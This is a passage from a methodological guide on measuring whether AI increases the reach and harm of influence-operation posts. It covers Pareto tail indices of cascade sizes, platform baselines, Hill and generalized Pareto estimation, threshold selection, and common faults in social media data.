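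Other operations try to silence people. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose reports mentioned hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. The operators' tactics included sending platforms forged evidence against critics to get their accounts removed. OpenAI argues that limited engagement is irrelevant in such a case and suggests looking at institutional capacity. But capacity measures the operator's resources, and a large staff may achieve nothing. A more direct measure would be the number of critics who lost their accounts and the size of the audiences they lost. For attacks on particular people, evaluators should count the targets and record what happened to each.

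### How harm grows with audience size

When harm does come from reach, the evaluator needs to know how fast it grows with the size of the audience. A simple model is

D = cX^β,

where X is the size of a post, D is the harm it does, c is a constant, and β sets how fast harm grows. At β = 1, every view does equal harm. At β = 0.5, a post with 100 times the views does only 10 times the harm, and at β = 1.5 it does 1,000 times the harm.

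If sizes follow a Pareto distribution, so does harm. A post does at least d of harm exactly when its size is at least (d/c)^(1/β). Putting that size into the Pareto formula gives

P(D ≥ d) = ((d/c)^(1/β)/m)^−α = (d/(cm^β))^−(α/β).

The tail index of harm is therefore α/β. Posts of the same size will differ in harm per view, but this leaves the index unchanged if those differences are unrelated to size and much less extreme than the differences in size. The table shows the results for α = 1.4. Its last column covers the earlier case in which AI lowers α to 1.3 among posts with at least 100 views.

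| β | Harm from a post with ten times the views | Tail index of harm | Share of harm from the most harmful 1% of posts | Rise in mean harm if α falls to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 2.8 | 5% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 1 | 10 times | 1.4 | 27% | 24% |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 1.17 | 52% | 86% |
| 1.4 | 25 times | 1 | Slowly approaches 100% as the sample grows | No finite mean |

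When β is well below 1, the outliers matter much less. At β = 0.5, harm has a finite variance, so ordinary averages work reasonably well. At β = 1.4, views have a finite mean but harm does not, so an average from a sample of ordinary size would depend heavily on its few largest posts.

None of the studies above estimated β, but Allen and colleagues found that differences in exposure almost entirely determined a link's impact, which fits a β near 1. The more widely seen group of links was also less persuasive per view, which suggests a β slightly below 1. However, their method treats every view of a given link as equally harmful, so it could not have detected an increase in harm per view as a story spreads.

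Repeated exposure is another reason to expect a β below 1 for persuasion. Harm grows more slowly than views if many of the extra views come from people who have already seen the message or already agree with it, as with the Russian posts in 2016. Velez and colleagues also found no clear sign that the stealth assistant's effect grew over the eight weeks. This is weak evidence because the average person in that group had only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income.

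A β above 1 requires each view to do more harm when the audience is larger. News coverage does not guarantee this. If every view carries the same small chance that a journalist picks up the story, a post with ten times the views has roughly ten times the chance of coverage, and expected harm still grows in proportion to views. For β to exceed 1, the coverage would also have to do more damage when the post is already popular, perhaps because politicians can ignore a rumour that 10,000 people have seen but not one that 10 million have. If the chance of coverage and the damage from it both grew in proportion to views, β would be 2 and the tail index of harm would be 0.7. β could not stay at 2 indefinitely as views increased, because the chance of coverage cannot exceed 100%.

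Eady and colleagues raise the related possibility that the Russian campaign had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Such an effect depends on how big a campaign appears, so harm could grow faster than reach. But people were reacting to the campaign as a whole, so their reaction is weak evidence about β for individual posts.

For persuasion, a β of 1 is a reasonable main assumption, with 0.7 as a check. For harm that comes through the media or politicians, evaluators should also try 1.2, because the estimate may change a great deal. In the table's example, the same fall in α raises mean harm by 8% at β = 0.7 and by 86% at β = 1.2.

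The exceedance rate ratio avoids most of this uncertainty. Under the model, β does not affect which posts reach 10,000 views, so AI raises their share by 58% in every row of the table. The evaluator needs β only to turn that increase into an estimate of total harm.

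## Establishing how often posts spread widely without AI

To interpret an exceedance rate for AI-assisted posts, an evaluator needs to know how often similar posts pass the same threshold without AI. The Twitter study by Goel and colleagues is a good starting point because it contains more than 200,000 large cascades and its data predate ChatGPT by ten years.

### A billion cascades on Twitter

Goel and colleagues collected tweets from July 2011 to June 2012 that linked to popular sites for news, videos, images and petitions. They found about 622 million different items, which people posted or reshared about 1.2 billion times. For each tweet, they checked whether anyone the user followed had already posted the same item. If nobody had, they counted the tweet as the start of a new cascade. Otherwise they attached it to the most likely source, which they estimate was correct about 95% of the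 time.

The average cascade size was 1.3, so ten original posts led to three reshares on average. About one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 accounts, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000.

The last two figures give a rough tail index, α. Cascades of 1,000 are 25 times rarer than cascades of 100, so α = log10(25), or about 1.4.

This estimate uses only two points, both rounded. If the true rate of cascades reaching 1,000 were anywhere between one in 70,000 and one in 150,000, α would be between 1.2 and 1.6. The estimate also applies only to large cascades. If α were 1.4 all the way down to single posts, one cascade in 631 would reach 100, which is over six times the real rate. A proper fit needs the full list of cascade sizes. Twitter has also changed since 2012, when a user's timeline showed everything that the accounts they followed had posted or retweeted.

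### Do the largest cascades dominate?

The Twitter figures allow a simple test of the premise behind concern about viral posts, which is that a small share of posts does most of the harm. The largest cascades account for well under half of all posts and reshares, and well under half of reshares alone. With α at 1.4 and no upper limit on size, cascades of 100 or more have a mean size of 350. Since they are one in 4,000 cascades, they add 350/4,000, or about 0.09, to the overall mean of 1.3. They therefore hold about 7% of all posts and reshares. Leaving out the original post in every cascade raises their share to about 29%.

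An earlier Messy Matters blog post by Sharad Goel, *This Post Won't Go Viral*, reports that across six online services, only 1% to 6% of adoptions were more than one step from an original post. Goel therefore rejected the idea that one post in a thousand might set off a cascade so large that most sharing happened in such cascades. But his figures measure how deep cascades go, and a shallow cascade can still be large. If 50,000 people reshare a celebrity's tweet directly, all of them are one step from the original.

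Measuring spread by views gives a different answer. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, which gave them access to view counts for *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (2024). They studied all 1.02 billion posts by American adults, Pages and Groups that someone reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. The 1.2% of posts with 100 or more reshares received 54.5% of all the views. On average, each got about 99 times as many views as a post with fewer reshares. The data exclude posts that nobody reshared, and including them would lower both percentages.

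Platform differences may explain some of the contrast with Twitter, but González-Bailón and colleagues also found a longer tail for views than for reshares within Facebook. One reason is that a reshare by a celebrity and a reshare by someone with 20 friends each add one to the cascade size, though the number of views they bring may differ a millionfold. Reshare counts also leave out people who only read a post, and a Page can have many such readers. CNN's Facebook Page alone had about 40 million followers.

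The premise therefore holds for views on Facebook but not for reshares on Twitter. Views are a better guide to harm than reshares, so it is reasonable to design an evaluation around the outliers. But there can be more than a handful of them. If an operation's posts did as well as the Facebook ones, about a dozen of every thousand posts reshared at least once would get 100 or more reshares.

### Newer data from other platforms

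Views are even more concentrated on short-video apps. *Shorter Is Different* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 248 million videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, with 4.7 million on Bilibili, where videos tend to be longer. It counted views over the first seven days for videos posted between 29 July and 12 August 2024. The top 0.1% of videos got 58.8% of the views on Kuaishou and 28.9% on Bilibili. Ordinary creators were also more likely to have a hit on Kuaishou, so an account's past record may be a weaker guide to its future views there.

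In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) worked out how TikTok numbers its posts and used this to collect nearly every available post from one hour of 10 April 2024. The 5.2 million videos had a mean of 2,533 views, but the most common view count was about 100. Error messages showed that users had created about 12 million posts in that hour. Many of the missing posts had since been deleted or made private, or were under review. This is a serious gap for research on influence operations, whose posts platforms often remove.

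*SILC* (2026), a study of video delivery, reports that play counts for 2.65 million TikTok videos follow a Pareto distribution. But the sample is unsuitable as a baseline because the videos come from the viewing histories of 100 volunteers. A video with ten times the views is roughly ten times as likely to appear in someone's history, so a true tail index of 1.4 would look like 0.4 in this sample.

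Cascades seem to be smaller on Bluesky than on Twitter. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) sampled 4,710 Bluesky repost cascades from March 2024, which contained 21,338 posts, an average of 4.5 each. A Twitter sample from the week before the 2022 US midterm elections averaged 18.7. The Twitter cascades were all about the election, which may explain part of the gap. But *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media* (2024) found that Bluesky users mostly wrote original posts, whereas resharing is more common on Twitter. Neither average is comparable with the 1.3 from 2011–12, because that figure includes posts that nobody reshared.

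Several of these studies allow a rough estimate of α. The large Facebook posts averaged 919 reshares, which implies an α of 1.12 if the Pareto tail starts at 100. If reshares are also capped at two million per post, the estimate falls to 1.02. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, fitted the tail directly for photos on Facebook. Notarmuzi, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Universality, criticality and complexity of information propagation in social media*, did the same for bursts of hashtag use on six platforms, including Twitter, Telegram and Weibo. For views, α can be calculated from the leading posts' share of the total, using the formula for the top share of a Pareto distribution.

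| Data | Measure of size | Tail index α | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter links, 2011–12 (Goel and colleagues) | Accounts in the cascade | 1.4 | Two points |
| Facebook photos, 2013 (Cheng and colleagues) | Reshares | 1.2 for users, 1.1 for Pages | Fitted tail |
| Facebook posts, 2020–21 (González-Bailón and colleagues) | Reshares | 1.0 to 1.1 | Mean of large posts |
| The same Facebook posts | Views | At most 1.16 | Share of views |
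| Hashtags on six platforms (Notarmuzi and colleagues) | Uses in one burst | 1.25 | Fitted tail |
| Kuaishou videos, 2024 (Chen, Liu and colleagues) | Views in seven days | 1.08 | Share of views |
| Bilibili videos, 2024 (same study) | Views in seven days | 1.22 | Share of views |

The estimates based on shares of views assume that every post follows the Pareto formula, which is unlikely for small posts. Even so, every other estimate is below 1.4, so 1.4 is a cautious planning assumption about how heavy the tail is. Evaluators should also try 1.1, because the top 1% of posts get 66% of the total at 1.1, compared with 27% at 1.4.

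### Why a few cascades become so large

The simplest model treats resharing like an infection. Each post or reshare leads to R further reshares on average, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the mean cascade size is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

The Twitter mean of 1.3 corresponds to an R of about 0.23. If every account had this same R and the number of reshares varied only by chance, fewer than one cascade in 10^30 would reach 100 accounts. The real rate was one in 4,000, so this version of the model greatly underestimates how often large cascades occur.

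Heavy tails appear in the simple model at its critical point, where R equals 1 and each share replaces itself on average. Sornette, Lippiello and Petrillo (2026), in *Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes*, give the standard result that the density of cascade sizes then falls as size to the power −3/2, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.5. That is a far heavier tail than any estimate in the table implies. Notarmuzi and colleagues also found that their hashtag data did not fit this result. They favour a model in which many people join in only after several contacts have done so, especially on political controversies. But a burst of hashtag use can include people reacting separately to the same news, so their finding may not apply to reshares.

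A better explanation for Twitter is that follower counts are extremely unequal. If every follower has the same small chance of resharing, an account with a thousand times the followers gets about a thousand times the direct reshares, and cascade sizes have the same tail index as follower counts. In the simulation that best matched Goel and colleagues' data, the tail index of follower counts was 1.3, close to the 1.4 estimated for cascade sizes. Sornette and colleagues similarly find that when some events trigger far more successors than others, cascade sizes have a power-law tail even below the critical point.

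Goel and colleagues tested the idea by simulating cascades on artificial networks of 25 million accounts, with all content equally contagious. Cascade sizes stayed close to their average when accounts had similar numbers of followers, but had a heavy tail when a few accounts had enormous followings. The simulation matched Twitter imperfectly. The best-fitting version implies a mean cascade size of at least 1.5, and the researchers tuned it so that about one cascade in 1,000 reached 100 accounts, four times the rate in their data. Still, it shows that a huge cascade does not require exceptional content, so an evaluator can't conclude from one very popular AI-written post that AI made it more shareable.

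The shapes of real cascades support this account. Goel and colleagues calculated the average number of steps between two accounts in the same cascade, which is about 2 if everyone reshares from one source. For images and videos, the median stayed below 3 even among cascades of 10,000 or more accounts, which is close to a pure broadcast. Petitions were an exception. Their median was 7 to 8, equivalent to a tree three or four generations deep.

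False posts on Facebook were another exception. Facebook limits users to 5,000 friends, while Pages can have any number of followers. Among posts with at least 100 reshares that fact-checkers rated false, users started 89%, and these posts spread slowly through long chains of people. González-Bailón and colleagues think this happened partly because Facebook's penalties for repeated misinformation targeted Pages and Groups. Posts from an influence operation that relies on ordinary user accounts may spread this way too, so evaluators should not assume the broadcast pattern applies everywhere.

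Content may also change as it travels. *Self-reinforcing cascades* (Hébert-Dufresne, Lovato and colleagues, 2024) models an item that starts with an intensity of 1. Each time the item reaches a new person, its intensity rises by 1 with probability p or falls by 1 with probability 1 − p. A branch of the cascade ends when intensity reaches zero or when the last person has nobody to pass the item to.

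If each person has three contacts on average, this model's critical value of p is about 0.029, compared with 0.33 when intensity plays no role. More importantly, the model produces power-law tails below the critical value as well as at it. The tail index is about 2.5 when p is 0.01 and falls to 1 as p approaches the critical value, so an index between 1 and 1.4 does not require fine tuning.

The authors suggest that this mechanism suits personalised posts better than exact reposts. If so, AI that rewrites a message for each new audience might make the tail heavier, as in the earlier case where α fell from 1.4 to 1.3. Nobody can test this from the tail index alone, because differences in follower counts produce similar values.

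### How well anyone can predict a post's spread

If evaluators could predict each post's reach from what they know beforehand, they could compare its actual reach with the prediction and attribute a consistent gap to AI. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict cascade sizes for 852 million tweets from February 2015, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last.

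| Information available before posting | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Content, including how earlier tweets of the same link had done | Under 5% |
| Basic facts about the account, such as follower count | Nearly 20% |
| The same facts plus the account's average retweets in the past | 42% |
| Everything, for tweets with complete information | 48% |

The account's past retweets alone predicted a tweet's spread almost as well as all the measures combined. This suggests that differences between accounts can easily hide an effect of AI-written text. Wording may still matter, because the content measures were coarse and covered things like the topic, the website and the time of posting, not how well the tweet was written.

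Better data might not make predictions much more accurate. Martin and colleagues simulated cascades in which they knew exactly how contagious each item was and who had posted it. When all items were equally contagious, this knowledge explained about 93% of the variance. When the items' R varied by just 15% around an average of 0.2, it explained only 60%, and the rest was luck. All these percentages are sensitive to the few largest cascades, so another week of tweets could give quite different ones.

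Prediction becomes easier once a post has started to spread. Cheng and colleagues predicted which of 150,572 Facebook photos from June 2013, all with at least five reshares, would reach ten. About half did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their model was right 79.5% of the time. It was right 78% of the time using only the timing of the first five reshares, and 56% using only the photo and its caption. Predictions of whether a photo would double its reshares also improved as it gained reshares.

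These results are compatible with those of Martin and colleagues, because early reshares already reflect much of a post's luck. For the same reason, evaluators should not adjust for early reshares when they estimate uplift. If AI helps a post by getting it early reshares, comparing it only with posts that started equally fast would remove part of the effect. Evaluators can safely adjust for the account's record before the study, provided AI had not already shaped it.

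### Matching the baseline to the operation

Baseline posts need to come from the same platform as the AI-assisted posts and be collected in the same way. In Martin and colleagues' data, tweets averaged about 2.1 retweets, seven times the 0.3 reshares per post in the 2011–12 data. Twitter may have changed in the three years between the two datasets, but Martin and colleagues also removed spam and kept only links to 100 popular English-language sites. *WhichTok?* (2026) compares tools for collecting TikTok videos on topics such as vaccines and Donald Trump, and shows that Apify, a commercial tool, returned videos with more views than TikTok's Research API. An evaluator who used Apify for AI-assisted videos and the API for the baseline could find an uplift that did not exist.

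Evaluators must also use the same measure of size throughout. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) reports that the highest numbers of shares and comments are about a hundredth of the highest numbers of views and likes. Evaluators should also count for the same length of time after each post. About two-thirds of the large Facebook posts kept gaining reshares for a week or more, so a seven-day count would miss some of their growth.

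The baseline depends on the period it covers, because platforms change their rules. Between July and December 2020, the number of Facebook posts with at least 100 reshares fell by about 30%. Among posts that fact-checkers rated false, it fell by about 90%. González-Bailón and colleagues link part of the decline to emergency moderation around the US election, though Meta did not give the academic researchers the further details they asked for. If an operation had started using AI that autumn, comparing its posts with those from the summer might have wrongly suggested that AI greatly reduced its reach. A platform's growth can also shift the baseline. *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) shows that followers became much more concentrated among a few accounts as users joined after the 2024 US election.

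A recent baseline will contain some AI-made posts. On the day that Steel and colleagues studied, TikTok had labelled 0.5% of posts as AI-generated, and the researchers found others without a label. If AI doubles the exceedance rate but a tenth of the supposedly unassisted posts also used it, the measured ratio would be about 1.8 instead of 2. An old baseline avoids this problem, but comparing posts from different periods can cause a much larger error, so it is usually better to use a recent baseline and allow for hidden AI use.

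Language limits a post's audience, so posts in Latvian are unlikely to spread as widely as posts in English. Cheng and colleagues found that even after a photo had been reshared 100 times, its final number of reshares was still related to whether the poster used English, although most other features of the content had stopped mattering. English-language baselines are the easiest to find, but an evaluator should not apply their rates to an operation in another language.

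Evaluators need to take the most care with account size. Among photos with at least five reshares, 11% of those from Pages reached 100 reshares, compared with 2% of those from users. Suppose Pages published 60% of the AI-assisted photos and 40% of the comparison photos. Even if AI had no effect, 7.4% of the AI-assisted photos and 5.6% of the others would reach 100 reshares, a ratio of 1.32. This ratio is slightly higher than the 1.29 expected if AI gave every post 20% more reach. Evaluators should therefore compare posts from the same kind of account with a similar number of followers and, where the data allow it, a similar record of past reshares.

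## Estimating the tail index

The tail index of 1.4 for Twitter came from two rounded figures in Goel and colleagues' results. An evaluator who has the full list of post sizes can estimate α properly, with a margin of error. The estimate helps show whether the mean and variance are finite, and it lets evaluators project how often posts will reach sizes that are rare or absent in their sample.

The usual procedure is:

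1. Plot the share of posts at or above each size, with both axes logarithmic.
2. Choose a threshold above which the curve looks straight.
3. Calculate the Hill estimate of α from the posts above the threshold.
4. Attach a standard error.
5. Repeat the calculation with other thresholds.
6. Compare the Pareto fit with rival distributions.

### The Hill estimate

The plot places the i-th largest of N posts at a height of i/N, and a Pareto tail appears as a straight line with slope −α. Many researchers have instead fitted a line to a histogram and used its slope. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) tests this method on 10,000 artificial values with a true tail index of 1.5. The histograms gave tail indices between about 0.2 and 0.5, which would wrongly imply an infinite mean, and the error bars did not show that these estimates were wrong.

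A much better method is the Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975:

α = k / Σ ln(x_i/u).

Here u is the threshold, k is the number of posts at or above it, and the x_i are the sizes of those posts. If the sizes follow a Pareto distribution above u, ln(x_i/u) has mean 1/α, so the estimate of α is one divided by the observed mean. Its standard error is roughly α/√k.

Suppose eight posts pass a threshold of 100 views, with 110, 125, 150, 190, 260, 400, 900 and 3,000 views. The natural logarithms of each view count divided by 100 add up to 9.31, so α is 8/9.31, or 0.86. The standard error is 0.86/√8, or 0.30, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 1.46. Because the interval includes values on both sides of 1, we can't tell from these posts whether the mean is finite. The interval is also too wide for useful projections. At an α of 0.26, 30% of the posts that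 pass 100 views would also pass 10,000, while at 1.46 only about one in 830 would.

The interval is approximate because the standard error formula works best with many posts. An exact interval for Pareto data, based on the distribution of the sum of the logarithms, runs from 0.37 to 1.55. The Hill estimate also tends to be too high in small samples. *Fast Tail Index Estimation for Power Law Distributions in R* (Munasinghe, Kossinna and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this by multiplying by (k − 2)/k when the smallest post in the data serves as the threshold. With a threshold fixed in advance, as here, the right factor is (k − 1)/k, which lowers the estimate from 0.86 to 0.75.

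Dropping the largest post raises the estimate from 0.86 to 1.19, which would imply a finite mean instead of an infinite one. But this is the kind of post evaluators are trying to learn about, which is a reason not to drop it as an outlier. If its view count is unreliable, they can use the modified Hill estimator in *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (Rácz, Ruppert and Filip, 2020), which ignores the exact sizes of the largest values but keeps the fact that they were larger than the rest. With the 3,000-view post treated only as "at least 900", the estimate is again 0.86. So the jump to 1.19 came from leaving the post out entirely, and its exact size hardly mattered.

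### Choosing the threshold

The threshold for fitting can be lower than the one that defines harm. If an evaluator cares about posts with 100,000 views but the curve is already straight from 1,000 views, starting at 1,000 provides many more posts to fit. Suppose 40 of 1,000 posts pass 1,000 views and the Hill estimate of α is 1.2, with a standard error of 0.19. The projected share of posts reaching 100,000 views is then 0.04 × 100^−1.2, or about one in 6,300. Over the 95% interval for α, the projection ranges from about one in 1,100 to one in 35,000.

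A low threshold biases the estimate by including posts that do not follow the Pareto formula, while a high one leaves few posts and makes the estimate noisy. On Twitter, the average slope is 1.8 between sizes 1 and 100 but 1.4 between 100 and 1,000, so a line fitted from size 1 would make very large cascades look much rarer than they are. It is safer to set the threshold slightly too high than slightly too low. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, the estimate quickly became inaccurate as the threshold fell below the true start of the power law, but changed only slowly as the threshold rose above that point.

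The threshold can't be so high that too few cascades exceed it. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026), a review of more than 40 methods, suggests keeping at least 20 exceedances, and Clauset and colleagues suggest about 50. Useful precision requires more. At an α of 1.4, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 200 exceedances, or about 800,000 original posts at the Twitter rate of one cascade in 4,000. Comparing α between two arms requires even more posts.

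The traditional way to choose a threshold is a Hill plot, which shows the estimate of α for each possible value of k. The evaluator looks for a flat stretch and takes α from there. Belzile and Davison say this is notoriously difficult because the line wanders like a random walk even when nothing is wrong. They recommend a logarithmic axis for k, which gives more room to the estimates based on only the largest posts. Neighbouring estimates also share most of their data, so a flat stretch is weak evidence that the threshold is right. In the eight-post example, thresholds of 100, 140, 200 and 300 give similar estimates of 0.86, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.81, but all four rely on the same three largest posts, and the standard error grows from 0.30 to 0.47 as the threshold rises.

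Clauset and colleagues proposed an automatic method. For each candidate threshold, it fits a Pareto distribution to the posts above it and finds the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted curves. It then selects the threshold for which this gap is smallest. This minimum-distance method is easy to run, requires no judgement by eye and has become standard in research on social networks. In their tests, it worked well when about 1,000 or more observations lay in the true power-law tail, but few studies of influence operations will have that many.

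*On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (Drees, Janßen and colleagues, 2018) found that the method often sets the threshold too high. The tests used data that followed a Pareto distribution throughout, where the best choice is to use every observation. In large samples, the method discarded more than a quarter of the data about 25% of the time and more than half about 8% of the time. The typical error in α was 37% larger than with all the data. The usual 95% intervals missed the true value more than 8% of the time because they ignore the uncertainty about the threshold.

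On simulated networks with settings based on links between pages on Baidu, a Chinese web company, the method's error was 7% above the best achievable. With settings based on Facebook wall posts, it was 50% above, this time because the method set the threshold too low. The method is a reasonable starting point, but evaluators should not assume that the threshold it chooses is correct.

One remedy is to resample the data many times and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of threshold, on each sample. The spread of the results then reflects both sources of uncertainty. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy and Tawn, 2023) presents a method that also accounts for uncertainty about the threshold when estimating very large values.

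A study of AI uplift should also use the same threshold in both arms. If an automatic method chose 200 views for the AI-assisted posts and 2,000 for the others, any bend in the curve between those sizes could produce a difference in α that had nothing to do with AI. Choosing the threshold from baseline data before looking at the AI-assisted posts avoids this. Repeating the comparison at half and double the threshold shows how much the result depends on that choice.

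### Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution

The Hill estimator assumes a heavy tail from the start. The main alternative makes no such assumption. It looks at the excess, the amount by which a post passes the threshold, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and α is 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the excesses follow an exponential distribution, which has a light tail. If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than −σ/ξ. The ordinary Pareto distribution is the special case σ = ξu.

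A mathematical result justifies this formula. For a very wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow it, much as averages approximately follow a bell curve. If the formula holds above one threshold, it also holds above any higher one with the same ξ, so evaluators can check whether their estimate of ξ stays steady as they raise the threshold. Another common check, a plot of the average excess above each threshold, works only when α is greater than 1, so it is risky for social media data, where α is often close to 1.

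The extra flexibility makes the generalized Pareto estimate less precise. With k exceedances, its standard error for ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, compared with ξ/√k for the Hill estimator. At an α of 1.4, that is 2.4 times as large, so the generalized Pareto fit needs nearly six times as many exceedances for the same precision. For the eight posts, the fit gives a ξ of 1.14, equivalent to an α of 0.88, which is close to the Hill estimate. But the approximate 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.3 to 2.6, and because a heavy tail requires ξ above zero, the eight posts don't establish that the tail is heavy unless we assume it, as the Hill estimator does.

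The generalized Pareto fit may still be the better choice for projecting how often very large posts occur. Belzile and Davison compared the methods on summer rainfall in Padua. As they lowered the threshold, the generalized Pareto projections of extreme rainfall stayed nearly constant, while the Hill projections rose steadily. With a few hundred exceedances, an evaluator can fit both and treat a large disagreement as a sign that the Pareto formula does not hold above the threshold. With only a few dozen, usually only the Hill estimate is precise enough to be useful, and the evaluator should then state that the heavy tail is an assumption.

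### Power law or lognormal

The Hill estimate is positive for any data, because every post above the threshold has a ratio x_i/u of at least 1. In the earlier height example, men over 190 cm would give an α of about 60, although height has no power-law tail. Rácz and colleagues advise considering other models whenever 1/α is below 0.3, which means an α above about 3.3. An analyst following this rule would consider other models for height but not for a widely spread lognormal distribution.

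On logarithmic axes, a lognormal curve keeps getting steeper and eventually falls faster than any power law. When sizes vary enormously, though, the bend is so gradual that part of the curve can look straight. One of Rácz and colleagues' test cases is a lognormal in which the natural logarithm of size has a standard deviation of 2.8. The table shows the typical Hill estimates for 10,000 posts drawn from it.

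| Posts above the threshold | Typical Hill estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (top 10%) | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 100 (top 1%) | 1.05 | 0.11 |
| 10 (top 0.1%) | 1.29 | 0.41 |

All of these estimates would look normal for social media data. The estimate rises with the threshold, which is a warning sign that the tail may not follow a power law. But the first increase could also occur in data with a power-law tail if the lowest threshold was too low, and the second is well within the margin of error.

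The difference matters most for projections. An evaluator who fitted a Pareto tail to the top 1% would expect about one post in 145,000 to be at least 1,000 times the threshold. The true rate for this lognormal is about one in 1.2 million. At 100 times the threshold, the projection is only about twice the true rate. If many posts in the sample have reached a given size, the evaluator can count them and doesn't need a model.

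A likelihood-ratio test compares two distributions. The evaluator fits both to the posts above the threshold and calculates how probable the observed sizes are under each. The one that makes the data more probable fits better, and a p-value shows whether the difference could easily be due to chance. If the p-value is large, the test does not show which distribution fits better. The evaluator can also check whether the Pareto distribution fits at all, since both distributions may fit badly. Clauset and colleagues do this by generating many artificial data sets from the fitted Pareto distribution and counting how many deviate from their own best fit at least as much as the real data do. They reject the Pareto distribution if 10% or fewer do.

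They applied these tests to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, such as city populations, book sales and deaths in terrorist attacks. They rejected the power law in seven. They could rule out the lognormal in only one, and the power law was clearly convincing only for the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. One of the seven data sets that failed was AOL's data on website visits, for which Newman had given a tail index of 1.4. The new estimate was 0.81, which implies an infinite mean, and a lognormal fitted significantly better than the power law. In small samples of 100 or fewer artificial observations, the tests typically did not reject a power law even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential distribution.

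Recent platform data are similarly ambiguous. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted how views and engagement varied between stories with little previous exposure on a video platform run by Snap, the maker of Snapchat. Views followed a straight line with a slope of about −1.5. Viewing time, favourites and sends to friends followed curves that steepened from a slope of −3 or −4 to −6 or −7, which resembles a lognormal distribution. None of the engagement measures clearly followed a power law.

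This result supports using a Pareto tail for views but not for engagement. The support is limited because the researchers judged the shapes from plots and reported no likelihood-ratio tests. The data also covered only stories shown by the platform's ranking system.

Shen and colleagues checked whether the ambiguity affected their decision. They were estimating how much engagement falls when an experiment shows viewers only part of the platform's content. Under a power law, this loss does not depend on how much content the platform has. Under a lognormal, having 100 times as much content would reduce the loss by only about a tenth, so their advice was nearly the same either way. An evaluator of AI uplift can also calculate the projected harm under both distributions. If the conclusion changes, the evaluator should report both results, since more tests on the same posts are unlikely to settle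 which distribution is correct.

### Faults in social media data

The formulas so far assume that every count is final, accurate and independent of the others. Social media data violate these assumptions in several ways, and some of the resulting errors are larger than the effect an evaluator is trying to measure.

**Upper limits.** A post's reach is limited by the size of its potential audience. Suppose the true α is 1.1 and posts above the limit are simply missing. The Hill estimate will average about 1.14 if the limit is 100 times the threshold, but about 1.41 if it is only ten times the threshold. Raising the threshold can therefore increase the error, especially for operations in languages with few speakers. Evaluators can usually spot a limit on the plot because the curve drops sharply at its right-hand end. They can then fit a power law with a cut-off, which fitted better than a pure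 power law in nine of Clauset and colleagues' data sets. If posts bunch up just below the limit, a simpler choice is the modified Hill estimator that Rácz and colleagues designed for light detectors that max out.

**Rounded and hidden counts.** Cascade sizes are whole numbers, and ignoring this can make an estimate badly wrong at low thresholds. When Clauset and colleagues applied the standard formula to whole numbers from 1 upwards, they got a tail index of 3.46 instead of the true 1.5. Replacing u with u − ½ in the formula removes most of the error for thresholds of about 6 or more. At a threshold of 100 the correction barely matters, and the eight-post estimate stays at 0.86. If a platform rounds the counts it displays, such as showing 1,249 views as "1.2K", the evaluator should set the threshold at a point where the displayed number changes, so that it is clear which posts pass. If a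 platform hides small counts, the threshold must be above the largest count it hides, and the evaluator should never record a hidden count as zero.

**Deleted posts.** If platforms remove posts regardless of how many views they have, α stays the same, although the number of posts falls. But popular posts attract more reports and attention from moderators. Suppose that each tenfold increase in views halves a post's chance of still being online when the evaluator collects the data. A true α of 1.4 would then be estimated as about 1.7. If moderators also remove AI-assisted posts more often, the distortion will differ between the arms and could hide a real increase in widely viewed posts.

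Evaluators can best protect against the effect of deletions by recording view counts repeatedly from the day of posting. The last count recorded for a deleted post is then a minimum for the size it would have reached. The evaluator can keep the logarithm for that count in the sum but leave the post out of k. If the platform had deleted the 3,000-view post in the example, the estimate would be 7/9.31, or 0.75. This assumes that, without the deletion, the post would have kept growing like others that reached the same size.

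Counting views on posts of different ages distorts the tail index, α, less than it distorts the exceedance rate. If older posts all have 50% more views than they had at seven days, their α is unchanged, but if α is 1.4, about 76% more of them pass any given threshold in the tail. α does change if large posts keep growing for longer than small ones, as viral posts may. An early count would then make the tail look lighter than it eventually becomes.

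Posts are often not independent, because posts from one account share an audience and one news event can lift many posts at once. Wang and Resnick (2017), in *Consistency of Hill Estimators in a Linear Preferential Attachment Model*, point out that most proofs that the Hill estimator approaches the true value assume independent or weakly dependent data. They extended the proof to one simple model of a growing network. In simulations of a more complex model, the estimates seemed to approach the true value but did not clearly follow a bell curve, so the usual confidence intervals may be unreliable. Their models describe how many links each member of a network has, and posts grouped by account could behave differently.

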